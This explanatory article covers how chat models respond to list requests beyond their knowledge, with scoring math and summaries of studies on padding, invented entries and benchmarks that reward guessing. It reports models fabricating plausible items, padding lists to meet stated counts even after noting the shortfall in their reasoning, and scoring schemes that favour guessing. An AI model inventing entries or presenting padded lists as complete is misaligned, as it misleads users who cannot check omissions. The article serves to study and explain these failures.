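# How chat models answer requests for specialised lists they cannot reliably supply

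## What a chat model can do when it cannot fill a list

A chat model is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict words, that has been adapted to answer users' messages in conversation. Many of the questions people ask it are list requests, which call for a set of items rather than a single fact, such as the drugs for a condition, the papers on a side effect, or the genes behind a disease. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark of such questions, describes what the user needs as the complete set of qualifying facts, with none fabricated. In specialised fields, a model may have learned only part of that set, and it can then respond in several quite different ways.

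Suppose a user asks a chat model for 20 genes linked to a rare disorder. The standard database for that disorder lists 12. The model can recall 7 of the 12 and no others.

Suppose a user asks for 20 genes and the model can correctly name only seven. It may fill the other 13 entries with invented items, which are entries that do not exist or do not meet the request. Invented items that look like real gene symbols are plausible inventions, and nothing in the reply distinguishes them from the seven correct genes. The model may instead follow the seven genes with placeholders, from "Gene 8" to "Gene 20", which fill entries without naming anything. It may name no genes and return a fallback string, a fixed phrase such as "N/A" or "I don't know". It may give a truncated list, stopping without comment after four genes when it could have named three more. Each correct gene missing from that list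 is an omission. Or it may list all seven genes and add that the list may be incomplete.

A model can mix these replies, and it can also fill slots by writing the same gene twice. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) sorts the entries of a generated list into correct, repeated and hallucinated ones.

Abstention means declining to answer because the knowledge is missing. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, treats abstention as a spectrum and uses the term "partial abstention" for replies that both answer and hold back. The seven genes with a caveat fit that description. The placeholders arguably do too, though the reader has to infer from how the entries look that the knowledge is missing.

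### Scoring the replies

Precision is the share of listed items that are correct. Recall is the share of all correct items that the list contains. Let G be the set of items in the reply and T the set of correct items. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) gives the formulas for questions with several right answers:

P = |G ∩ T| / |G|

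R = |G ∩ T| / |T|

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R). If a list has g items, c of them correct, and the full set has t items, this simplifies to 2c / (g + t). For the padded list of 20, precision is 7/20, recall is 7/12 and F1 is 14/32.

| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | Warning to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 known genes, 13 plausible inventions | 35% | 58% | 0.44 | none |
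| 7 known genes, then "Gene 8" to "Gene 20" | 35% or 100% | 58% | 0.44 or 0.74 | visible gaps |
| Fallback string only | undefined | 0% | 0 | yes |
| 4 known genes | 100% | 33% | 0.50 | none |
| 7 known genes, note that the list may be incomplete | 100% | 58% | 0.74 | yes |

The reply with placeholders gets two scores because the placeholders can be counted in two ways. If "Gene 8" counts as an entry, it is wrong, and the reply scores no better than the list with invented entries. If it counts as an empty slot, the reply has seven entries, all correct. The fallback string lists nothing, so its precision is 0/0, which is undefined, and the usual convention sets its F1 to zero.

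*Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, part of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook on information retrieval, explains that F1 uses a harmonic mean because a system that returns everything has perfect recall, so its ordinary average of precision and recall could never fall below 50%. For example, a reply listing all of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes would contain all 12 correct ones, at a precision of 0.06%. Its ordinary average would be about 50%, while its F1 would be about 0.1%.

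F1 still leaves out a good deal. It gives the seven genes the same 0.74 with or without the caveat. It gives 0.75 to a reply with all 12 correct genes and 8 invented ones, which for many purposes is far more dangerous than the honest list of seven. It also rewards some guessing. Suppose the model has listed its seven genes and an eighth candidate has probability p of being correct. Adding it changes the expected score from 14/19 to 2(7 + p)/20, which is a gain whenever p exceeds about 37%. In general, the break-even probability is half the current F1, so a candidate that is more likely wrong than right can raise the score. From a blank reply, any guess with some chance of success will raise it. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran list this kind of gap among the limitations of their own benchmark, which does not reward abstention.

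Which list is better also depends on its use. The Cambridge textbook contrasts people browsing the web, who want every result on the first page to be relevant, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who put up with a lot of noise in order to miss little. The general F measure has a weight for this, β, and values above 1 favour recall:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

At β = 2 the padded list scores 0.51 and the four-gene list 0.38, which reverses their ranking under F1. A laboratory that intends to test every candidate anyway might accept the new ranking, but someone copying the list into a leaflet for patients should not.

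All these figures are calculated as if the database were correct and complete. If a thirteenth gene exists but is not yet in the database, a model that names it will get a lower precision score even though the answer is correct.

### Where the items come from

A chat model produces all of these replies by the same procedure. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called next-token generation, can produce answers because the training text contains many questions followed by answers. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?",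 the word "Charles" is a probable continuation, and "Darwin" is a probable continuation after that.

The model doesn't look anything up in this loop. It relies only on its parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. The model stores most of its facts in them during pretraining, when it repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. Each miss leads to a small change that makes the right token likelier. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from training, without a search tool or a supplied document. A chat product with a search tool might fetch the 12 genes, provided it runs the search and can reach the database.

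A model assigns probabilities to possible answers, unlike a database, which either has a row or lacks it, so saying that the model "knows" seven genes is a simplification. Ivgi and colleagues give the example of a correct fact whose first token has a probability of 0.51. The fact appears if the software always takes the most probable token, but it may be left out if the software samples at random. The same question asked twice can therefore return seven genes once and six the next time.

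Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. Instruction tuning then trains it on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions paired with suitable responses, and preference alignment pushes it towards the kinds of responses that people or another model ranked above alternatives. These later stages strongly influence the form of a reply. "List 20 genes" is an instruction, and 20 entries satisfy its form whether or not they are correct.

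Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Ivgi and colleagues distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherent randomness, by the fact that more data or a better model can reduce it. Token probabilities alone do not show clearly which kind is present. A model that knew all 12 genes could begin with any of them, so its probabilities for the first entry might be spread over 12 symbols, while a model that knew none might still concentrate its probability on a single wrong symbol.

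In the example, the model cannot fill 13 slots, for two reasons. Five are for genes that the database lists but the model has not learned; a model with more knowledge would fill them. The other eight have no right answer, because the user asked for 20 genes and the database has 12. Ivgi and colleagues write such requests on purpose. One of their prompts introduces a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Another asks for 25 manga by an artist who does not exist, so the fitting answer is "N/A". Ordinary users make such requests by accident, since people who don't know the true count naturally ask for a round number.

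### Why specialised lists are hard

Rarity is the most obvious reason. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web-scale training text as following a steep power law, in which a small part of knowledge appears constantly and most of it appears infrequently. *RPDR* (2026), which covers question answering about such facts, defines a question as long-tail when the frequency of its subject, f(e), is no higher than a chosen threshold τ. It also warns that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. For a rare disorder, better-known diseases with similar symptoms are therefore a hazard, because their genes are real and well-formed, and the training text mentions them far more often.

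A complete list also requires the model to recall many such facts at once. If a model had a 90% chance of recalling each of the 12 genes, and these chances were, unrealistically, independent, it would produce all 12 only about 28% of the time. A user who got the full list once would have little reason to expect it again.

Some lists also require exact answers. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran treat "NE Patriots" as a correct recall of "New England Patriots", which is reasonable because both name the same team. But BRCA1 and BRCA2 are different genes on different chromosomes, so a model that gets only the digit wrong has still given the wrong gene. Similarly, a small error in the volume or page numbers of a journal article sends the reader to a different paper.

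Finally, the person asking is often poorly placed to check the answer. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran count it as an advantage of lists that a reader can audit each entry independently. That works for finding wrong items, though it takes 20 lookups in the example, but it doesn't reveal omissions. To discover that five genes are missing, the user would need the full list of 12, which is what they were asking for.

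### Wrong, missing and withheld

When a question has only one answer, a wrong reply also omits the right one. In a list of genes, these errors can occur separately. An invented gene is a false positive and lowers precision, while an omitted gene is a false negative and lowers recall. Some evaluations make the same distinction for whole answers. *HaluMem* (2025), which tests the memory systems of AI agents, reports separate rates for questions that a system answers with fabricated or incorrect information and questions that it leaves unanswered because the memory is missing.

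Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran give two worked scoring examples. In the first, a model is asked which films won the Silwerskerm Award for best feature between 2017 and 2022. It names three of the four winners, omits *Kanarie* and adds *Wonderlus*, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. *Wonderlus* is a real film that was nominated, and it counts as an invented item only because it did not win. In the second, the model must list Dua Lipa's works that were nominated for a choreography award, with the years of the nominations. It gives two of the four, both correct, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The answer with a false entry therefore gets the higher F1, although a reader who mainly wants to avoid repeating an error would prefer the other answer.

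A model may also leave a list empty because the content is disallowed, whatever it knows. This is a policy refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs of requests to separate policy refusals from those due to lack of knowledge. A question about how to find someone's phone number can be unanswerable because the person is fictional, or improper because the person is real and the number private, and the two replies may read much alike. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for both kinds of refusal. For list requests, it is more useful to limit the term to refusals due to lack of knowledge, because the remedies differ. A search tool may supply genes that a model cannot recall, but it does not make a disallowed list permissible. Counting policy refusals as ignorance also makes estimates of how much a model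 knows too low.

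## How a list is generated item by item when knowledge runs out

### Another entry or the end

After each entry, a chat model either ends the list or begins another entry. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, express the probability of a whole list as a product of these steps. For a request q and entries e₁ to eₖ:

P(list | q) = P(e₁ | q) × P(e₂ | q, e₁) × … × P(eₖ | q, e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × P(stop | q, e₁, …, eₖ)

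Each factor depends on the entries the model has already written. The model does not assemble a set of genes and then copy it out, and it cannot delete an entry after writing it. A model that reasons before answering can draft a list first, but it generates the draft the same way.

The factor for an eighth entry is the product of two probabilities. The first is the chance that the list continues after seven entries, which is 1 − s if s is the chance of stopping there. The second is the chance that the eighth entry, if there is one, is this particular gene. Missing knowledge directly affects the second, because after the model in the gene example has written its seven genes, no correct symbol is much more likely than the alternatives. It affects the first only if training has made the model likely to stop when it lacks knowledge.

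Suppose the most likely eighth symbol is wrong and has a probability of 6%, with the rest spread thinly over hundreds of others. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, will add the 6% symbol to the list, where it looks the same as an entry that had a probability of 90%. The number of such entries that follow depends on the chance that the model stops after each entry. If that chance is 20%, the model adds about four more on average and reaches 20 entries only about 5% of the time. If it is 1%, the list reaches 20 entries about 88% of the time.

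Several common features of a request make the model less likely to end the list early. In ordinary text, an introduction that promises 20 items usually precedes 20 items, so an ending after seven is improbable. An opening "1." sets up a numbered list. Once the model has written a line break and "8.", it has passed the natural place to stop, and an entry is almost the only plausible continuation.

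A fixed output format can force a model to keep adding entries. Many programs ask a model for JSON, a text format that software can read, and supply a schema, which describes the fields and lists that the reply must contain. A schema can set a minimum number of entries. If the decoding software enforces that minimum, it blocks the token that would close the list until the list is long enough.

### The pull of a stated number

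Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, measured how much a stated number alone changes the length of a list. So that the models would not have to rely on memory, they supplied 558 real documents, such as emails and job advertisements, each containing zero to six of the items to be listed. They tested eight open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), from Qwen3.5-0.8B to Olmo 3.1 32B. The basic instruction was to list all the items, and the schema sometimes added a minimum number of items higher than the document contained.

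In one example, an email contains a single request, about how much time a colleague spends on certain matters, but the schema requires at least three requests. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, then a sentence saying that the accountants realise the answer is a guess, then "Thanks, Alan".

The table shows how often lists exceeded the true count when the document held fewer items than the stated number k (3 or 5).

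| Request | Lists longer than the true count |
|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% |
| Maximum of k in the schema | 35.7% |
| "Up to k" in the instruction | 42.7% |
| "Exactly k" in the instruction | 50.9% |
| Minimum of k in the schema, not enforced | 55.4% |
| The same, plus a line saying that a shorter list is fine | 31.0% |
| Minimum of k, enforced by the decoder | 90.1% |
| The same, with "N/A" allowed as an entry | 51.0% |

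The 34.5% in the first row is ordinary error, since models often copy out sentences that are not requests. This error does not explain the rise when models are given a minimum. When a model had returned exactly the right list without being given a number, adding an unenforced minimum led to padding in 35% of cases, compared with 5% for a maximum. A minimum did not lengthen the lists for documents that already held enough items.

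Barali and Paudel partly accept the argument that a model is just following instructions when it fills three slots because the schema requires three. They still count the padding as a failure, because the instruction to list everything concerns the document at hand, whereas a programmer writes the schema before seeing any document. They add that a rule favouring the schema's minimum would accept any filler.

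The line permitting a shorter list reduced padding to below its level in requests that specified no number, but the share of true items that the models missed rose from 17% to 24%. A change that makes a model more likely to stop after the last true item can also make it more likely to stop before reaching that item.

A number in the prompt can have this effect without a schema. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Barali and Paudel, 2026), models looked for errors in short passages of learners' English. Each passage had three to seven errors, and the prompt stated a count. When the stated count rose from two below the true number to two above it, the counts from four GPT and Claude models rose by 82% to 94% of that increase. Counts from Gemini models barely changed.

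When a minimum number of items was set but not enforced, about 63% of the extra entries were real text from the document but not the kind of item requested. A model answering from memory has no document to copy from, so its extra entries must come from its parameters or from the list it has already written.

### Twenty-five answers where at most fifteen exist

Ivgi and colleagues studied such requests in *From Loops to Oops*. Most of their results come from TriviaFacts, a set of 95 questions they filtered by hand from nearly 300. The questions are about well-known subjects, and each has at most 15 correct answers (an appendix gives the limit as 10). The prompt specifies 25 items and ends with "1.", so it combines two of the pressures against stopping.

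Three other datasets vary the difficulty. Qampari contains 100 questions with answers from Wikipedia. FakeQampari replaces the subjects of those questions with made-up names, so they have no correct answers. BioGeneration contains prompts for biographies of 125 people, 25 from each of five levels of popularity, to test whether the same behaviour appears in prose.

Ivgi and colleagues ran these prompts on open models from 2023 and 2024. The Pythia family was the most useful for comparison because its eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all had the same training data and procedure. The team also tested OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, along with instruction-tuned versions, including Dolly, which is based on Pythia. Saved checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo let them test the same model at different points in pretraining. They left out the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 because its output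 was so poor that they suspected a faulty upload.

A program then sorted the entries. It ignored capitals, punctuation and articles, and accepted an entry as correct if its overlap with a listed answer reached an F1 of 0.55. It counted any other entry as invented the first time it appeared, and counted every later appearance of any entry as repeated. In manual checks, the whole process was right in over 95% of cases.

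One sample list of 25 planets in the solar system begins with the eight planets. Next come Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which are real bodies that orbit the Sun but are not planets. The remaining 12 entries repeat the last four of these names.

### From repetition to invention

Within the Pythia family, larger models gave more correct answers and repeated themselves less, but they also invented more answers. OLMo and Llama 2 showed the same trend, which also held on the Qampari questions. Longer training had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated entries. With further training, correct and invented answers replaced many of the repetitions.

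Ivgi and colleagues suggest that a model repeats earlier entries because they are known to be plausible in the context. On that account, a larger model invents more because it has learned more names of the right general kind. After Neptune in a list of planets, a small model might write "Mars" again, while a larger one could add "Ceres".

On FakeQampari, whose questions are about made-up subjects, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than one billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while the share of repetitions fell. None of the models abstained. Better recall cannot explain this shift, because there is nothing to recall about made-up subjects.

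Instruction tuning also led to fewer repetitions and more inventions. The change was modest in Dolly and much larger in OLMo and Llama, which had received more of this training. The exception was Llama 3 70B, whose instruction-tuned version produced fewer correct, repeated and invented entries alike because it often ended the list early or changed the subject. Among the entries it gave, the share of inventions rose only slightly. Instruction tuning had apparently made this model more likely to stop, but no more reliable in the entries it chose.

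The biographies gave similar results. For very rare people, larger Pythia models stated more facts and invented more of them. This only partly agrees with earlier work by Min and colleagues, who devised the biography test and found that larger models within a family were generally more precise. Ivgi and colleagues acknowledge the difference. A model that writes twice as many facts can produce more false ones even if a smaller fraction of its facts are false, so a study's conclusion can depend on whether it reports the number of false facts or the fraction.

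### The order of failures within one answer

The same sequence appeared inside single lists. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia almost always gave correct answers first, then inventions, then repetitions. To test this, Ivgi and colleagues labelled a repetition 1, an invention 2 and a correct answer 3, and defined a score for a list of n labels f₁ to fₙ:

ShiftScore = (number of steps where fᵢ₊₁ ≥ fᵢ) / (n − 1)

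Each list's score was compared with the average score for random shuffles of the same labels. The difference was far too large to be chance for every combination of model and dataset tested, with p-values below 10⁻⁸.

This statistic is weaker evidence for the sequence than the p-values suggest. The planet list, with 8 correct, 5 invented and 12 repeated entries in that order, scores 22/24, or 0.92, against about 0.67 for a random shuffle. The reverse order would score 1. A high score therefore shows that entries of the same type cluster together, but only the plots of individual lists show the direction. Part of the order is also unavoidable. The first entry can't be a repetition, and once every correct answer has appeared, only inventions and repetitions remain.

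Even so, evidence from a stronger model suggests that reliable facts tend to come first. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These declines are small, but a model can pad a biography with general remarks, whereas a numbered list of genes needs a specific name in every slot.

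Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations. One was that early errors cause later ones. They changed facts in the first sentence and had GPT-4o continue, but the accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and later sentences showed no lasting harm. Another was that length itself causes errors. If so, a longer passage on someone's early life should have made the following section on their career less accurate, but accuracy stayed near 92.5%.

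The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. A test of this compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Splitting the text between topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points. This suggests that when a model lists genes, the eighth is usually worse than the first more because the better candidates have already been used than because of errors in the first seven.

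Errors can still carry over in other settings. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of longer conversations, counts false references from a model's first reply that reappear in later replies. A user who asks for "ten more" after a flawed list may get some of the same errors again.

### Sampling and permission to stop

*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes that repetition tends to persist once it has begun, especially under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Most chat products instead sample tokens at random, using probabilities adjusted by a setting called temperature (τ). The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A lower temperature favours the most likely token. At τ = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%.

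Ivgi and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the largest Pythia model at a range of temperatures. At higher temperatures, the model repeated itself less but made up more entries, and the number of correct answers fell. The same happened with other models and with top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. A random draw can break a loop but adds no knowledge, so the new entry is usually wrong. That error is also harder for the user to notice than a gene listed nine times.

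Models still invented answers when the prompt did not ask for 25 of them. Without that number, average repetitions per question still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as Pythia models grew, and invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. However, models with only pretraining had little practice at stopping, because their training texts came in blocks of fixed length. They generally wrote until they reached their token limit, and the closest they came to ending an answer was changing the subject.

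A further test showed these models how to end a list early. The prompt began with three lists that each announced 25 items but stopped short, such as one naming the two moons of Mars, before a new list began. Pythia and OLMo abstained slightly more often but still invented over seven items per question on average. Llama 2 and Llama 3 often changed the subject as shown, though the proportion of invented items still grew with model size. One small Pythia model appeared to follow the examples very well only because it wrote five entries and then repeated them indefinitely.

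Ivgi and colleagues added an instruction for instruction-tuned models to give only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all of the models invented more than they had without it. The paper suggests that the models were presumably "sure" of their inventions. The wording may also have weakened the instruction, because it began by telling the model to complete a list, and the list was still supposed to have 25 items. Barali and Paudel gave newer models plainer permission to stop, and seven out of eight wrote shorter lists than they did with the same minimum and no such permission.

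### How much of this holds for recent models

The models in *From Loops to Oops* are old, and most of its tests pressed them to continue. The newer studies here do not ask models for 25 answers from memory, as that paper did, but several test parts of its conclusion.

Loops have become less common but still occur. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) leaves nonsense out of its analysis because the best models rarely generate it, which fits a shift towards plausible errors. But *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found repetitive or incoherent text in 6.8% of generations, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a loop in Gemini 2.5 Pro but calls such cases uncommon. In an example from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), a small Nvidia model wrote that it should ask the user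 to clarify, then generated more than 19,000 further tokens of analysis until it hit the limit.

The claim that stronger models invent more has mixed support. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer open models on research mathematics, without internet access. The newer model gave more fabricated references per response in every pair, because it cited far more. The fabricated share of references rose from 10.2% to 20.1% for DeepSeek and from 5.3% to 13.8% for Kimi, but it stayed flat in one Qwen pair and fell from 22.2% to 14.7% in the other. The paper suggests that the newer models learned to cite while using a search tool and continued to do so without one. If so, the increase comes from a particular kind of training rather than from general strength. In medicine, larger models seem to do better. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large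 Language Models* (2026), the smallest model from each developer gave the fewest verifiable references.

Training also affects whether a model stops. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models how people had reacted to a social media post, but gave them only the numbers of likes and replies. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when answering in prose, and in all 40 when a JSON schema required an answer. Among three Claude models given the same schema, Haiku 4.5 never invented a reaction, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 13%. Haiku is the smallest of the three, so size alone cannot explain the order.

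The type of slot also mattered. In a second test, about a customer's phone call with no transcript, GPT-5.5 always invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed set, but it invented entries for a required list of complaints in only 3 of 20 trials. The minimum count therefore had much less effect than in the open models that Barali and Paudel tested, though this was only 20 trials of one model.

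Reasoning before answering does not reliably solve the problem. Under an unenforced minimum, Qwen3.5-9B padded 81% to 83% of its lists with reasoning on, compared with 43% to 47% without it. Barali and Paudel searched the reasoning and found phrases about the shortfall in 88% to 89% of the padded cases, so the model had usually written that there were too few items before filling the list anyway. Ignorance of the shortfall cannot explain those lists, but they might result from training that rewards guesses or compliance with a format.

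## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and three colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace guessing to two causes. Pretraining leads a model to generate some false statements even if its training text contains none. Later training could correct this, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guesses. In the paper's first example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

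### Judging statements and generating them

The argument about pretraining begins with a different task, in which a model must classify statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements are valid, sampled in proportion to how often they occur in the training text. The other half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors.

A language model can do this task without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The model accepts a statement if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and his co-authors prove that:

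error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), so |V|/|E| is only about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up. If both terms are close to zero, a model that misjudges 20% of the statements on some subject will get at least about 40% of the statements it generates wrong.

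The proof uses a test that is half valid statements and half errors, so twice the model's error rate in judging them equals the fraction of errors it accepts plus the fraction of valid statements it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts 10% of all errors must generate those errors at least 10% of the time. Suppose it also rejects 30% of valid statements, weighted by how often they occur. A calibrated model gives about 30% of its probability to everything it rejects. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements take up very little of that 30% and nearly all of it goes to errors. With the accepted errors included, the model would generate errors about 40% of the time.

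The bound depends on δ being small. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model's δ is close to 1. Pretraining should produce a small δ, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better simply by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together. The result therefore applies to models that imitate text well, and it does not show that errors are inevitable. A program that answered from a database of questions and answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else would make none.

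### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling has patterns that they can learn. Birthdays have none, so a model cannot work out a date that its training text leaves out. For facts like these, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate, s, is the share of training examples that answer a question found nowhere else in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

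The number of singletons is used to estimate how many facts the training text leaves out altogether; the singletons are not themselves the facts that the model gets wrong. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 plants that a botanist has collected belong to species found only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next plant will belong to a species not yet in the collection. Similarly, a large number of singletons suggests that many more facts are missing from the training text.

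The correction terms matter for small datasets. With 20% singletons and a million training examples, the square-root term is almost 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate for birthdays falls below 8%. With a billion examples, the minimum error rate is about 19%.

A model can seldom infer the gene from the name of a rare disorder, just as it can seldom infer a birthday from a person's name. The links between genes and disorders are not completely arbitrary, though, since related disorders often involve related genes, and a model can learn some of those patterns. The theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer, written in one way. Kalai and his co-authors extend their general framework to longer replies by counting any reply with at least one falsehood as an error, so a list with 19 correct genes and one invented gene counts the same as a list of 20 invented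 genes. They accept that considering degrees of error would be more natural.

Some errors don't come from a missing fact. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes errors like V3's to a model that is poorly suited to the task.

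### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

After pretraining, developers can train a model to say "I don't know", and many do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers an explanation for why models still guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it surveys mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale from 1 to 10, but may still score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

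Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can expect to score:

p − (1 − p)L

With no penalty, this is simply p, so any guess with some chance of success beats "I don't know". With a penalty, answering pays only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To set this threshold at a chosen confidence t, the penalty must be t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that would put the threshold at 67%.)

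Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets eight of them right.

| Penalty per error | Confidence needed to answer | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 68 | 60 |
| 1 | above 50% | 36 | 60 |
| 3 | above 75% | −28 | 60 |
| 9 | above 90% | −220 | 60 |

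The same reversal occurs with real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, compares OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, the figure that usually appears on leaderboards.

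The arithmetic shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not that models guess for this reason. The paper's explanation for that relies on the claim that developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms, so their choices favour models that guess. This claim is plausible but much harder to check than the arithmetic.

### How F1 rewards guesses in a list

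F1 penalises wrong entries in a list only mildly, since an extra entry raises the expected score whenever its probability of being correct is more than half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, if the probabilities are calibrated, the list that maximises F1 includes every item whose probability is at least half that maximum.

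A model might know seven of a disorder's 12 genes and have four more candidates, with probabilities of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% of being correct.

| Genes listed | Probability of the last one | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | known | 0.737 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.750 |
| 9 | 40% | 0.752 |
| 10 | 30% | 0.745 |
| 11 | 20% | 0.730 |

The best list has nine genes, and half of its F1 is 37.6%. The rule therefore includes the ninth gene, which is more likely to be wrong than right, and excludes the tenth. If each correct gene earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 3, the model should stop at the seven it knows, which would score 7. Listing nine would lower the expected score to 4.6.

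Because the threshold depends on the best achievable score, a model with less knowledge of the subject should guess more. Suppose another model can reliably list only two of the 12 genes and has ten other candidates, each with a 20% chance of being correct. Listing just the two gives an F1 of 0.29. Adding all ten raises the expected score to 0.33, even though each is less likely to be correct than the 30% candidate that the better-informed model was right to leave out. On average, eight of the 12 entries will then be wrong.

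Lipton and colleagues also prove that in the extreme case where every item looks equally likely to be correct, the best policy is to list them all, however rare correct items are. This caused problems in practice when they assigned subject labels to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. If a program lacks useful evidence about rare labels and is scored on F1 averaged over all labels, it does best by assigning those rare labels frequently.

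Since F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%, so F1 is unsuitable for a user who wants only genes that are at least 75% certain. For the weighted score Fβ, the same algebra gives a threshold of F/(1 + β²), where F is the best score. At β = 0.5, which favours precision, the threshold is 80% of the best score. At β = 2, which favours complete lists, it is only 20%, so the score also encourages much weaker guesses.

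Anyone who uses F1 to choose between models or prompts for a list task may therefore choose the one that invents more items. None of this proves that developers train chat models to maximise F1 on lists.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some benchmarks now deduct points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including health, law and software engineering. Each has a single short answer, such as a name or a number. The models have no search tool, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

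Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in these groups, the main score is:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The penalty for an error is 1, so guessing raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50%. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right, or i/(p + i + a). It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained, rather than how often its answers are wrong.

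The difference is large in practice. The table shows the published results and figures calculated from them. The calculated figures are approximate because the published numbers are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% | about 0 |
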